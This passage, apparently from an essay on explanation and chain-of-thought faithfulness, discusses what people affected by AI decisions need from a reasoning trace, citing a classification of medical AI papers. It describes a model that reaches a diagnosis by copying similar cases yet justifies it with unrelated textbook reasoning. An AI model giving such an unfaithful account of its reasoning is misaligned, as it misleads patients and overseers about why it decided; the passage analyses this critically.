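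Someone affected by a decision needs a trace that gives all the reasons they could challenge or act on (completeness), in language that they, and not just an expert, can understand (legibility). Simulatability is useful too, because people often want to know what would have changed the result.

These needs can differ in medicine. Barez and colleagues classified recent papers that use chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 14 of the 35 on medical AI relied on the trace as a real account of how the model worked. They also discuss the view that an explanation can be valuable even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but justify it with textbook knowledge, and a doctor could still use the textbook argument to check the diagnosis. But if the model recommends against treatment and the patient appeals,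 a textbook argument that played no part in the decision could lead the patient to contest the wrong reason.
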